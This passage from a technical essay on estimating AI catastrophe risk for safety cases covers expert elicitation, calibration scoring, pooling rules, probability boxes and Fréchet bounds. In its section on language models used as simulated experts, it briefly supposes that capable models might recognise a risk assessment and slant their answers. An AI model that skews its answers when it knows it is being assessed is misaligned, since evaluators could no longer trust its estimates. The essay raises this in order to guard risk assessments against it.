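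Fitting a distribution can even change the answers the expert gave. Suppose she had put the 95th percentile at $200 million and left the other two values alone. A lognormal distribution has only two parameters, and no choice of them matches all three values. The least-squares fit on the logarithmic scale moves her median from $10 million to $12.6 million and her 95th percentile down to $178 million. *Using Probability Boxes to Model Elicited Information* (Roelofs and Roelofs, 2012) notes that modellers sometimes assume a distribution for mathematical convenience, and shows how to calculate with the quantiles directly. A named distribution is justified when someone can give a reason for its shape.

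### Ways of asking

In most questions, the analyst fixes either the probability or the value. With fixed probabilities, the analyst names 5, 50 and 95 percent and the expert supplies the dollar amounts. Some studies use more quantiles. In *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of treatment for obstetric fistula, experts gave a median, a 50 percent range and a 90 percent range. With fixed values, the analyst names an amount, such as $1 billion, and the expert supplies the probability of exceeding it. Both formats give points on the same cumulative curve, so an analyst can use them together.

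SaferAI's questions follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts answer alone, discuss each other's answers, then answer again, and the analyst combines the second set. Each answer consists of a low value, a high value, a best guess and a confidence level. This format rests on the idea that people are less overconfident when they choose their own bounds and then say how sure they are of them.

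These four numbers don't determine how much probability an expert puts above her interval and how much below it. If she is 80 percent confident that a success rate lies between 0.05 and 0.3, her probability of a rate above 0.3 could be anything from 0 to 0.2. An analyst who reads 0.3 as her 90th percentile has assumed that the remaining 20 percent is split evenly. The analyst could avoid this assumption by also asking her how likely a rate above 0.3 is.

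The best guess is also ambiguous, because the expert might mean the mode, the median or the mean. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) advises against asking only for a best guess for this reason. SaferAI's researchers cite evidence in their cyber study that experts tend to report the mode, the most probable value. The three values differ greatly for skewed quantities. If the illustrative losses followed the lognormal curve, the mode would be $1.4 million, the median $10 million and the mean $27 million.

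Experts can state any quantile an analyst asks for, but nobody can check the extreme ones. Over twenty questions, an expert whose 95th percentiles are right should see about one true value exceed them. If her stated 99.9th percentiles are really 99th percentiles, she understates the chance of exceeding them by a factor of ten, yet twenty questions would still show no exceedance 82 percent of the time. Because exceedances are so rare, she also gets hardly any practice at judging these quantiles. This is a good reason to stop near the 5th and 95th percentiles. The fixed-value format lets an analyst ask directly about a loss of $1 billion, but it doesn't give the expert any experience of losses that large.

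### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's *classical model* is the best-tested way of checking experts. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers *seed questions* from her own field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. If N is the number of seed questions, pₖ the share that bin k should contain and sₖ the share that it does contain, the test statistic is

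T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ).

T is zero when the shares match perfectly. If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *calibration score* is the probability that a value drawn from that distribution is at least as large as the expert's T.

A short test can pass a badly overconfident expert. Suppose four of ten true values fall outside her 90 percent intervals, two on each side, and the other six split evenly above and below her medians. Her intervals contained the truth only 60 percent of the time, yet her score is 0.10, above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The same proportions over twenty questions would give a score of 0.006, so she would fail.

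Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that less than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. This figure counts experts who passed a test, so it doesn't translate into a single hit rate for 90 percent intervals, but it does mean that an analyst can't take an unchecked 90 percent interval at face value. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's in the same panel. Even the best expert failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5 percent level in 7 of the 33 studies.

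The classical model uses these differences to weight the experts. It multiplies each expert's calibration score by a measure of how concentrated her distributions are, gives no weight to experts below a calibration cut-off, and averages the distributions of the rest using these weights. This requires full distributions, so the model spreads probability evenly between quantiles and ends each curve 10 percent beyond the range of the experts' answers. On a dollar scale, that rule would end the illustrative loss curve near $110 million. An analyst can instead use the calibration scores only to select experts, without filling in the curves between and beyond their quantiles.

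### What the out-of-sample tests found

A fair test of the weights needs questions that were not used to set them. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. For each study, they set the weights on 80 percent of the seed questions, scored the result on the rest, and repeated this for the different possible splits. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The team also shuffled answers at random among each panel's members to see whether luck could explain the differences between experts. The shuffled panels did not reproduce those differences.

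However, the combined score multiplies calibration by informativeness, and performance weights scored higher because of their informativeness. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights and an expected 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated assessor. Cooke and colleagues reasonably describe this as a large gain in precision for little loss of accuracy. The trade is less attractive for a safety case, because a narrower range doesn't help if the truth lies above it. The held-out tests are also weak. With ten seed questions, each split leaves two for testing, and an expert whose 90 percent intervals contain the truth only 70 percent of the time has a 49 percent chance of getting both right.

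Other researchers' results were less favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that a first cross-validation by Robert Clemen found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and that a later analysis of 40 studies by Lin and Cheng found no significant difference. Both analyses removed one question at a time, which Cooke considers biased against performance weights.

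A panel's estimates can depend heavily on a few people. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* reports that two of nine participants, both surgical residents, passed the test on 14 seed questions and received 93 percent of the weight. Their estimates of mortality were lower than the panel's, so the range of pooled risks across the cases fell from 21–63 percent to 12–51 percent. Fourteen questions are thin evidence for lowering every risk estimate, though the two residents may well have been right. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

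The seed questions may also provide less information than their number suggests. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines seed questions that share a common driver, such as questions about the same economic indicator in several countries. If that driver takes an unusual value, it pushes many answers into the same bin, and a well-calibrated expert looks wrong about all of them. In Calleo's simulations, the standard test, which should reject 5 percent of calibrated experts, rejected up to 68 percent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

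### Why seed questions hardly reach catastrophic events

Seed questions must have known answers, and there are none for AI catastrophes, so an analyst has to ask about ordinary events instead. She might ask a security specialist how many ransomware attacks a government agency recorded last year. A good score on such questions shows that the specialist is well calibrated about ordinary attacks. Weighting the specialist's opinion on a billion-dollar attack by that score assumes that this calibration carries over to events outside anyone's experience, and the seed questions can't test that assumption.

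Waiting for outcomes does little to show which expert is right. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe this decade a probability of 0.001, another gives it 0.25, and the decade passes without one. The first expert had given that outcome a probability of 0.999 and the second 0.75, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.33. Jackson and colleagues add that risk models are meant to help prevent the outcomes that would validate them.

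The answers to seed questions about AI, such as benchmark scores, prices and incident counts, would probably also all depend on how fast the technology advances. Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, then however many questions are asked, together they are worth no more than about 15 independent ones.

SaferAI's researchers had no known answers against which to score the nine cybersecurity experts in their cyber study, so they tried a weaker check. Someone whose estimate is far from the group's ought to be less certain of it, so they measured the correlation between the width of each expert's range and its distance from the group average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation may indicate overconfidence, but an expert who disagrees with the group and gives a narrow range could also be the only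 one who is right.

### Pooling 0.001 and 0.25

Lohn used probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25 for the sceptical and concerned groups in the debate on existential risk. An analyst who needs a joint figure has at least three options. The average is 0.1255, or about 0.13. The *geometric mean of odds* converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), and takes the square root of their product:

√[(0.001 / 0.999) × (0.25 / 0.75)] ≈ 0.0183,

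which corresponds to a probability of about 0.018. The *envelope* keeps the whole range from 0.001 to 0.25. The two single figures differ by a factor of seven, and nothing in the experts' answers accounts for that difference. The table shows how the rules respond when the panel changes.

| Panel | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.018 | 0.001 to 0.25 |
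| 0.000001 and 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.0006 | 0.000001 to 0.25 |
| Nine experts at 0.001, one at 0.25 | 0.026 | 0.0018 | 0.001 to 0.25 |

Averaging amounts to believing one expert chosen at random. Lowering the sceptic's estimate further hardly changes the average, because the worried expert alone contributes at least 0.125. But adding more sceptics lowers it, so whoever selects the panel has a large influence on the result. That is acceptable only if the members are equally credible and reasonably separate sources.

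The geometric mean treats the experts' odds as readings that are equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor. One extremely low estimate can therefore drag the result down, and a single answer of zero makes it zero, whatever the other experts say. An advantage of the geometric mean is that it handles new evidence consistently. If both experts learn something that multiplies their odds by four, the geometric mean also rises fourfold, so the order of updating and pooling doesn't matter. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.29 if the experts update first, but 0.36 if the analyst pools first and doesn't revise the weights when updating.

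The envelope needs no weights. It assumes only that the right answer lies between the lowest and highest estimates, an assumption that can fail if every expert overlooks the same thing. Its weakness is that adding experts can widen it but never narrow it. If 99 experts answer between 0.001 and 0.01 and one answers 0.9, the envelope's upper end is 0.9. A safety case depends on that upper end, so that one expert's answer determines the outcome.

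This is most likely to happen with a large panel, no screening and an unclear question. In SaferAI's cyber study, one expert's figure for the effect of AI was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. A similar mistake upwards would have set the ceiling. Discussion between rounds helps catch such mistakes. But an analyst shouldn't drop an expert just for giving an extreme estimate, since that expert may know of a route to harm that the others have missed. A sensible compromise is to publish the full envelope, the reasons behind its highest estimate, and the range without that estimate.

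Pooling doesn't require complete curves. Suppose another expert on the illustrative attack puts the 95th percentile of the loss at $1 billion instead of $100 million. Her probability of a loss above $1 billion, given success, is 0.05, while the original percentiles allow any value from 0 to 0.05. The equal-weight average ranges from 0.025 to 0.05, and the envelope ranges from 0 to 0.05.

Averaging experts' percentiles is a mistake. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90 percent intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either interval and contains no value that either expert considered likely. In the studies Colson and Cooke examined, distributions built this way failed the 5 percent calibration test in 18 of 33 cases.

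### A 272-expert panel and order-of-magnitude bands

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used fixed values in a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm for the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations.

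Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average was 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent, and it fell to 12 percent with mitigations. Forecasting tournaments had produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, for example 800 million deaths.

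Spreading points over levels is a good example of partial elicitation, because the experts didn't have to choose a curve. The published averages lose much of that advantage because they hide how individual answers varied. An average of 21.5 percent could mean that everyone answered about 20 percent, or that a fifth of the panel was nearly certain and the rest answered close to zero. The interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent shows how far the average might move with another sample of similar experts. Individual opinions must range more widely, and Saeri and colleagues found that disagreement about severity was sharpest in the tails. The number of experts rating a risk also varied from 34 to 163, so the envelopes for different risks wouldn't be directly comparable.

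The scale limits what we can learn from the answers about extreme losses. The "severe" level ended at $10 billion and the "catastrophic" level began at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belonged to neither. The top level had no upper limit. An expert who worked in whole points couldn't express a probability between 0 and 1 percent, the range that contains the tournament estimates. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

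Likelihood bands require less precision. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors place each likelihood in a band about a factor of ten wide and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. They argue that point probabilities are inappropriate where there is little or no historical data. Murray and colleagues describe the method as multiplying the probability that a capability exists, the probability of misuse if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone misuses it.

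A band gives the analyst a lower and an upper probability, as long as both ends are kept through the calculation. If each of the three factors lies between 0.01 and 0.1, their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand, a range of three orders of magnitude. Reporting the product as a single tenfold band would discard most of that uncertainty. Assessors also don't state their confidence in a band, so one who is nearly certain of it gives the same answer as one who is guessing.

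### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, and few people know both AI and a particular kind of attack well. SaferAI and other researchers have therefore asked language models to answer as experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran the most thorough test of this approach so far. They gave a model five professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and asked for estimates with reasons. If the human study they were imitating had more than one round, another instance of the model summarised the answers and the panel revised its estimates.

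To check accuracy, they hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and missed by about 5 percentage points on average. The stated ranges, which matter more than the central estimates to an analyst who wants quantiles, were much less reliable. They contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

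The panels also matched human experts fairly well on some questions. In an earlier study, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers with AI help were to develop working malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by only 5 points. The models and humans disagreed more on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers, and on distant extrapolations. The models' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under strong warming was about half the human median.

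Several results suggest that simulated panels understate uncertainty. Estimates from different profiles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the summary, while estimates from the same profile on different models differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4. An envelope around five profiles of one model therefore mostly reflects that model's estimates. In SaferAI's cyber study, answers also varied less among simulated experts than among human ones, and the human estimates gave the total risk a heavier tail. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, although the instructions implied that it could do everything the weaker one could.

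Simulated experts have the advantage that they can answer thousands of seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy rose from 85.9 percent with five seed questions per subject to 87.4 percent with fifty. Using models removes the shortage of seed questions for ordinary knowledge, but there are no more catastrophes to test models on than there are to test people on.

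Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the systems estimating the risk share a basic design with the systems being assessed. A blind spot in the technology could affect both the danger and the estimate of it. More capable models might also recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and slant their answers. Jackson and colleagues don't rule out simulated experts, but they want human oversight and validation against other evidence. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and the disagreement between different base models. An envelope built that way would be wider than one from a single model's final round, but it would still miss errors the models share from training on much of the same text.

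## Probability boxes

An analyst can draw everything that an expert's quantiles allow as a *probability box*, or p-box, which is a pair of cumulative curves between which the true curve F must lie. With L for the lower curve and U for the upper one,

L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(x) for every x.

In the illustrative attack, let M be the largest possible loss. Given that the attack succeeds, the three percentiles produce this box:

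| Loss x | L(x) | U(x) | Probability of a loss above x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1 million | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 |
| $1 million to $10 million | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| $100 million to M | 0.95 | 1 | 0 to 0.05 |

To bound an exceedance probability, the analyst reads both curves at the chosen loss and subtracts each value from one. At $1 billion, the curves are at 0.95 and 1, so the exceedance probability lies between 0 and 0.05. To bound a quantile, she finds the loss at which each curve reaches the chosen probability. The upper curve reaches 0.75 at $10 million and the lower curve reaches it at $100 million, so the 75th percentile lies between those amounts. The 99th percentile lies between $100 million and M.

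The box also bounds the mean, because the mean of a quantity that can't be negative equals the area between its cumulative curve and the line at height 1. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the general formula, which for a quantity between 0 and M is

∫₀ᴹ (1 − U(x)) dx ≤ mean ≤ ∫₀ᴹ (1 − L(x)) dx.

For the illustrative losses this reduces to placing the probability in each band at the bottom of the band, and then at the top. In millions of dollars:

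lowest mean = 0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.95

highest mean = 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 100 + 0.05 × M = 49.55 + 0.05M

The highest possible mean is about $100 million if M is $1 billion, and about $50 billion if M is $1 trillion. So it depends mostly on M, which the expert never gave. This matters for models like SaferAI's, which report expected damage and get the upper end of the damage range from a fitted curve.

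### What a box admits and what it loses

A p-box is a simple kind of credal set. It contains every distribution whose cumulative curve fits between the two bounds, including many that an analyst would think absurd. The highest mean above comes from a distribution in which 5 percent of losses are exactly $1 million, 45 percent are $10 million, 45 percent are $100 million and the rest are M. No one would expect losses to come in only four sizes, but this distribution is consistent with the percentiles. An analyst who wants to exclude such distributions has to state what else she knows and recalculate the bounds.

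Two curves can't express some kinds of knowledge. Suppose the experts on the illustrative attack are sure that no loss falls between $20 million and $60 million, because the attacker either gets stuck in one office or reaches the whole company. The true curve must then be flat between those amounts, but it can be flat at any height from 0.50 to 0.95, so the box doesn't change. Troffaes, Miranda and Destercke (2011), in *On the connection between probability boxes and possibility measures*, give the box's upper probability for an interval as U at the top of the interval minus L at the bottom. Here that is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, even though the experts are sure no loss falls in that interval.

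Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, give another case, using the weights of evidence from belief functions. One body of evidence puts half its weight on the interval from 1 to 3 and half on the interval from 2 to 4. Another puts half on 1 to 4 and half on 2 to 3. Both produce the same box, but only the second guarantees that the value lies between 2 and 3 with a probability of at least one half.

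These losses are tolerable in a safety case because they only add distributions. As *A complete characterization of normal cones and extreme points for p-boxes* (2022) notes, every set of distributions generates a box that contains the whole set. A ceiling computed from the box may be too high, but it can't be too low if the original set was right. The tightest box also gives the same answer as the full credal set for the probability that the loss exceeds a single stated amount.

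### Expert answers that are inconsistent or vague

Troffaes and Destercke (2011), in *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling*, describe expert elicitation as a natural source of p-boxes. The case study by Roelofs and Roelofs concerns the inputs that governments get from experts when there are no data or no time for a full study. It covers three situations: quantiles with no known distribution shape, as in the illustrative attack's box; quantiles that don't match the shape the expert has in mind; and answers that are themselves intervals.

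The illustrative expert who puts the 95th percentile at $200 million instead of $100 million is an example of the second, if she also believes that the losses are lognormal. No single lognormal curve matches all three of her percentiles, so an analyst could fit one to each pair and keep all three curves. The probability of a loss above $1 billion is then 0.0005 using the lower pair, 0.0041 using the outer pair and 0.0057 using the upper pair. A box restricted to one family of curves is called *parametric*, and one that allows any shape is called *free*. The parametric range here is far narrower than the free box's range of 0 to 0.05, but it's only as reliable as the expert's reason for believing the losses are lognormal.

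For the third situation, suppose the illustrative expert says only that the 95th percentile lies between $50 million and $200 million. The lower curve now stays at 0.50 until $200 million, which raises the upper probability of a loss above $150 million from 0.05 to 0.50. The upper probability of a loss above $1 billion is still 0.05. Vagueness about a quantile therefore widens the box near that quantile but may make no difference at larger losses.

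### Boxes from a mean and a standard deviation

Suppose an analyst has the average loss μ but no quantiles. If losses can't be negative, those of at least c contribute at least c × P(loss ≥ c) to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. It follows that

P(loss ≥ c) ≤ μ / c.

By *Markov's inequality*, if the mean loss is an illustrative $26.6 million, the probability of a loss of $1 billion or more is at most 0.027.

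A standard deviation σ lowers the ceiling. Let X be the loss, let t be a positive amount, and choose any number u of zero or more. Whenever X exceeds its mean by at least t, the square (X − μ + u)² is at least (t + u)². The average of that square is σ² + u², so Markov's inequality gives

P(X ≥ μ + t) ≤ (σ² + u²) / (t + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest when u = σ²/t, which gives *Cantelli's inequality*:

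P(X ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

With an illustrative standard deviation of $65.8 million and t = 973.4, the ceiling is 0.0045. No formula that uses only the mean and standard deviation can give a lower ceiling, because a distribution with 0.45 percent of its probability at $1 billion and the rest at about $22.2 million has this same mean and standard deviation.

The two figures are the mean and standard deviation of the lognormal curve through the illustrative percentiles. That curve gives a loss above $1 billion a probability of 0.0005. Assuming only its mean and standard deviation, and not its shape, gives an upper bound about nine times as high. The percentiles allow any mean from $9.95 million upwards, depending on M, so an analyst who asserts a mean of $26.6 million is already making a strong claim about the largest losses. Ferson and colleagues also point out that analysts rarely know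 only the mean and variance of a quantity, and that a mean and variance estimated from a small sample need different, wider limits.

The choice of shape can matter much more than in this example. *Probability bound analysis*, a paper on health economics, compares boxes with the usual Monte Carlo approach, giving both the same means and standard deviations. One input is the rate at which patients move between two states of health, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.0167. The Monte Carlo version assumes that this rate follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities. The probability of a rate above 1.1 is then about 3 in a billion. Given only the mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality allows a probability of up to 2.7 percent.

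An analyst who has both percentiles and a mean can draw a box for each and keep only the region where they overlap. In the illustrative example, the percentiles cap the probability of a loss above $1 billion at 0.05 and the mean caps it at 0.027, so the overlap gives 0.027. Ferson and colleagues warn that a bound found this way is safe but may not be the tightest possible, and in this example a tighter one exists. If a share p of the losses is at least $1 billion, the smallest mean consistent with the percentiles is 9.95 + 900p, in millions of dollars. Setting that equal to the known mean of 26.6 gives p = 0.0185, the highest probability consistent with both the percentiles and the mean.

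### Boxes from data

With a random sample, an analyst can draw a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov band*, which extends a fixed margin above and below the cumulative curve of the observations. In repeated samples, a 95 percent band encloses the whole true curve at least 95 percent of the time, whatever its shape. The margin is 0.338 for 15 observations, the sample size in an example from Ferson and colleagues. If an analyst had records of 15 comparable attacks, all costing less than $1 billion, the band would still allow a probability as high as 0.34 for a larger loss. Lowering that limit to 0.05 would take about 740 such records.

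The band is loose in the tail because it has to hold at every point at once. It also doesn't limit how large the unseen values can be. In the same example, the upper bound on the mean rises by about 0.34 for every unit the analyst adds to the assumed maximum.

Ferson and colleagues caution that such a box, like any confidence interval, can fail to contain the true distribution. If three inputs each have a 95 percent confidence band, an analyst can count on all three being right only 85 percent of the time. The bands also require independent observations from a source that doesn't change, but attackers change their methods.

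*Robust estimation of risks from small samples* (Tindemans and Strbac, 2013) presents a method developed for power grids, where failures are rare and expensive.

1. Sort the n observations. Together with the smallest and largest possible values, they divide the range into n + 1 intervals.
2. Draw a random set of n + 1 weights that add up to one, with every such set equally likely.
3. Calculate the mean with each weight at the lower end of its interval, and again with each weight at the upper end.
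4. Repeat many times. For a 95 percent interval, take the 2.5th percentile of the low means and the 97.5th percentile of the high ones.

The data determine how much probability each interval is likely to have, but the method makes no assumption about where the probability lies within an interval. On average, 1/(n + 1) of the probability lies above the largest observation. With 15 observations that is about 6 percent, and in 95 percent of the draws it is below 18 percent, compared with 34 percent for the band. Without a largest possible value, the method gives no finite upper limit on the mean.

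Engineers usually attach a much simpler interval to the average of a Monte Carlo run. Tindemans and Strbac compared their method with two standard choices, Student's t and the bootstrap, which resamples the observed values. They drew 10,000 samples of 50 observations each from a lognormal distribution cut off at 50, and counted how often each 95 percent interval contained the true mean. They then added a 1 percent chance of the maximum value.

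| Method | Lognormal, true mean 1.65 | With rare extremes, true mean 2.13 | Typical upper limit with rare extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 90.3% | 68.9% | 2.60 |
| Bootstrap | 90.1% | 70.0% | 2.64 |
| Tindemans and Strbac | 98.7% | 98.8% | 5.42 |

The standard intervals fail because a sample of 50 has about a 60 percent chance of containing none of the added extreme events. The box method protects against this, but its upper limit is twice as high. It also needs the cap of 50, which was correct in this test.

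The same paper estimates the risk of blackouts in a simulated network of 1,000 nodes and 1,998 lines, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of failing. Tindemans and Strbac simulated 10,000 cases for each number of simultaneous failures from two to five. They didn't simulate six or more failures, and assumed only that the loss in those cases was between nothing and a total blackout. The expected share of demand lost was between 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The cases they didn't simulate account for less than 1 percent of that upper limit, because the probability of six or more failures is only 7.4 × 10⁻⁸.

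This is a better way to treat scenarios outside a model than setting their contribution to zero, as SaferAI does with its leak term. It works for the network because the failure rate of the lines determines how likely the omitted cases are. Nobody has a comparable figure for the routes to harm that an AI risk model leaves out.

### What narrows a box

*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) starts with a box based only on a minimum and a maximum, and describes how it tightens as the analyst adds a mean, a median or further quantiles. How much a new fact helps depends on the question. The table starts from the three illustrative percentiles and a largest possible loss of $10 billion, and makes one change at a time.

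| Change to the illustrative inputs | Highest probability of a loss above $1 billion | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | $550 million |
| The distribution has a single peak | 0.045 | $280 million |
| The 99th percentile is $400 million | 0.01 | $166 million |
| The largest possible loss is $800 million | 0 | $90 million |

Assuming that the distribution has a single peak helps less than one might expect. The peak must be below $100 million, because the percentiles put as much probability between $1 million and $10 million as in the much wider band between $10 million and $100 million. Above $100 million, then, larger losses cannot be more likely than smaller ones. This rules out a lump of probability at the maximum, but the top 5 percent can still be spread evenly from $100 million to $10 billion, which would put most of it above $1 billion.

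Ferson and colleagues rightly say that knowing a distribution's shape can tighten a box considerably, but how much it helps depends on what else the analyst knows. If the illustrative density is highest at zero and falls steadily from there, and the mean is $26.6 million, Markov's upper bound halves, from 0.027 to 0.013.

A cap on the possible values is the most powerful assumption to add and the easiest to get wrong. Ferson and colleagues warn against underestimating the range, since the largest observed value may be far below the largest possible one. A future cyberattack could cost more than any to date, though an insurer's policy limit does cap what that insurer pays.

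### Calculating with boxes

Risk models add and multiply quantities, so an analyst needs to add and multiply boxes. Ferson and colleagues credit Williamson and Downs (1990) with practical algorithms for this. The analyst cuts each box into horizontal slices, each of which becomes an interval with a fixed probability. If two quantities are independent, she pairs every slice of one with every slice of the other, multiplies their probabilities, and applies ordinary interval arithmetic to their intervals. Adding up the probabilities in order of the new intervals' lower ends gives the upper curve of the new box, and doing the same with the upper ends gives the lower curve. When the curves are smooth, she rounds each slice outwards so that the slicing can't exclude the true distribution.

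The illustrative box needs only four slices, with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Suppose two such attacks succeed independently, and M is at least $1 billion. Of the 16 pairs of slices, only those with at least one attack in the top slice can total more than $1 billion. Their combined probability is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the probability of a total above $1 billion is between 0 and 0.0975. These pairs are also the only ones certain to total more than $100 million, but any pair with at least one attack in the top two slices could. The probability of a total above $100 million is therefore between 0.0975 and 0.75.

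Pairing every slice of one input with every slice of the other is correct only if the inputs are independent. *Probability-box propagation with interval prediction models*, a 2026 tutorial by Hu, Chen and Patelli, pairs each slice only with the slice at the same level of the other input, which is correct if the inputs always rise and fall together. When nothing is known about how the inputs depend on each other, the calculation needs different bounds.

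Another problem is that interval arithmetic can give too wide a range when a quantity appears twice in a formula. Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with a fixed but unknown probability p between 0.1 and 0.3. The probability that one attempt fails and the next succeeds is (1 − p) × p. Interval arithmetic multiplies the range 0.7 to 0.9 by the range 0.1 to 0.3 and gets 0.07 to 0.27. The true range is only 0.09 to 0.21. The calculated range is wider because it combines p = 0.3 in one place with p = 0.1 in the other. Rewriting the formula as ¼ − (p − ½)², where p appears only once, gives the correct range.

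In interval arithmetic, repeating a variable only makes the range wider. If the software instead treats the two appearances as independent random quantities, its answer can look exact but fail to enclose the true one. For example, if X is 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin, X − X is always 0, but treating the two appearances as independent gives −1 and 1 a probability of a quarter each.

Many analysts use nested sampling instead. An outer loop draws values for the uncertain parameters, an inner loop simulates chance events given those values, and the analyst reports the range of the results. That range is usually too narrow, because the outer loop rarely reaches the worst combination. If ten parameters are drawn uniformly and independently, the chance that one draw puts all ten in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion. Slicing includes the ends of every interval directly in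 the calculation.

Even checking both ends of an input's interval may not be enough if the result doesn't move steadily in one direction as the input rises, as Hu and colleagues point out. For p between 0.3 and 0.8, p(1 − p) is 0.21 at one end and 0.16 at the other, but reaches 0.25 at p = 0.5. The analyst then needs an optimisation that searches the whole interval, which can be slow for a large simulation. A chain of products and sums takes little computation, and free software can do it. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) shows that a programmer can define a parametric box just by entering intervals where the parameters of a distribution would go.

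### Are boxes too wide to be useful?

The main complaint about p-boxes is that they become too wide to be informative. The illustrative box does not show which values between 0 and 0.05 are more likely, and the upper bound of $50 billion on the illustrative mean does not help someone set a budget.

Some of this width comes from poor calculation, through repeated variables, crude overlaps of boxes or known constraints that the analyst left out. The complaint is fair about these faults, and the analyst should correct them. The rest comes from missing evidence, and the analyst can narrow it only by adding evidence or an assumption.

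Whether the box's width matters depends on the limit the analyst has to meet. If a safety case must show that at most one successful attack in ten would cost more than $1 billion, the illustrative box is enough. If the limit is one in a thousand, the box is too wide to show that it is met, although the lognormal curve would meet it with a probability of 0.0005. The analyst would then know to look for more evidence about the upper tail. A well-supported 99th percentile of $400 million would lower the box's upper bound to 0.01, which is still ten times the limit, while more precise values for the 5th percentile or the median wouldn't lower it at all.

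## Combining steps whose dependence is unknown

The range of 0 to 0.05 for the probability of a loss above $1 billion applies only if the illustrative attack succeeds, so the analyst also needs the probability that all three steps succeed. Multiplying the steps' probabilities of 0.1 each gives 0.001, but that is correct only if the steps are independent. If their dependence is unknown, the analyst can still calculate the smallest and largest values this probability could have.

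### The Fréchet bounds

Let A and B be events with probabilities a and b. They can't both happen more often than the rarer of them happens, so P(A and B) is at most the smaller of a and b. For the lower limit, consider the ways of falling short. The probability that at least one of the two fails to happen is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), so the probability that both happen is at least 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) = a + b − 1. If that is negative, the limit is zero. Together:

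max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

Similar reasoning covers "A or B". At least one of the events happens at least as often as the likelier one does, and at most as often as the two probabilities added together:

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

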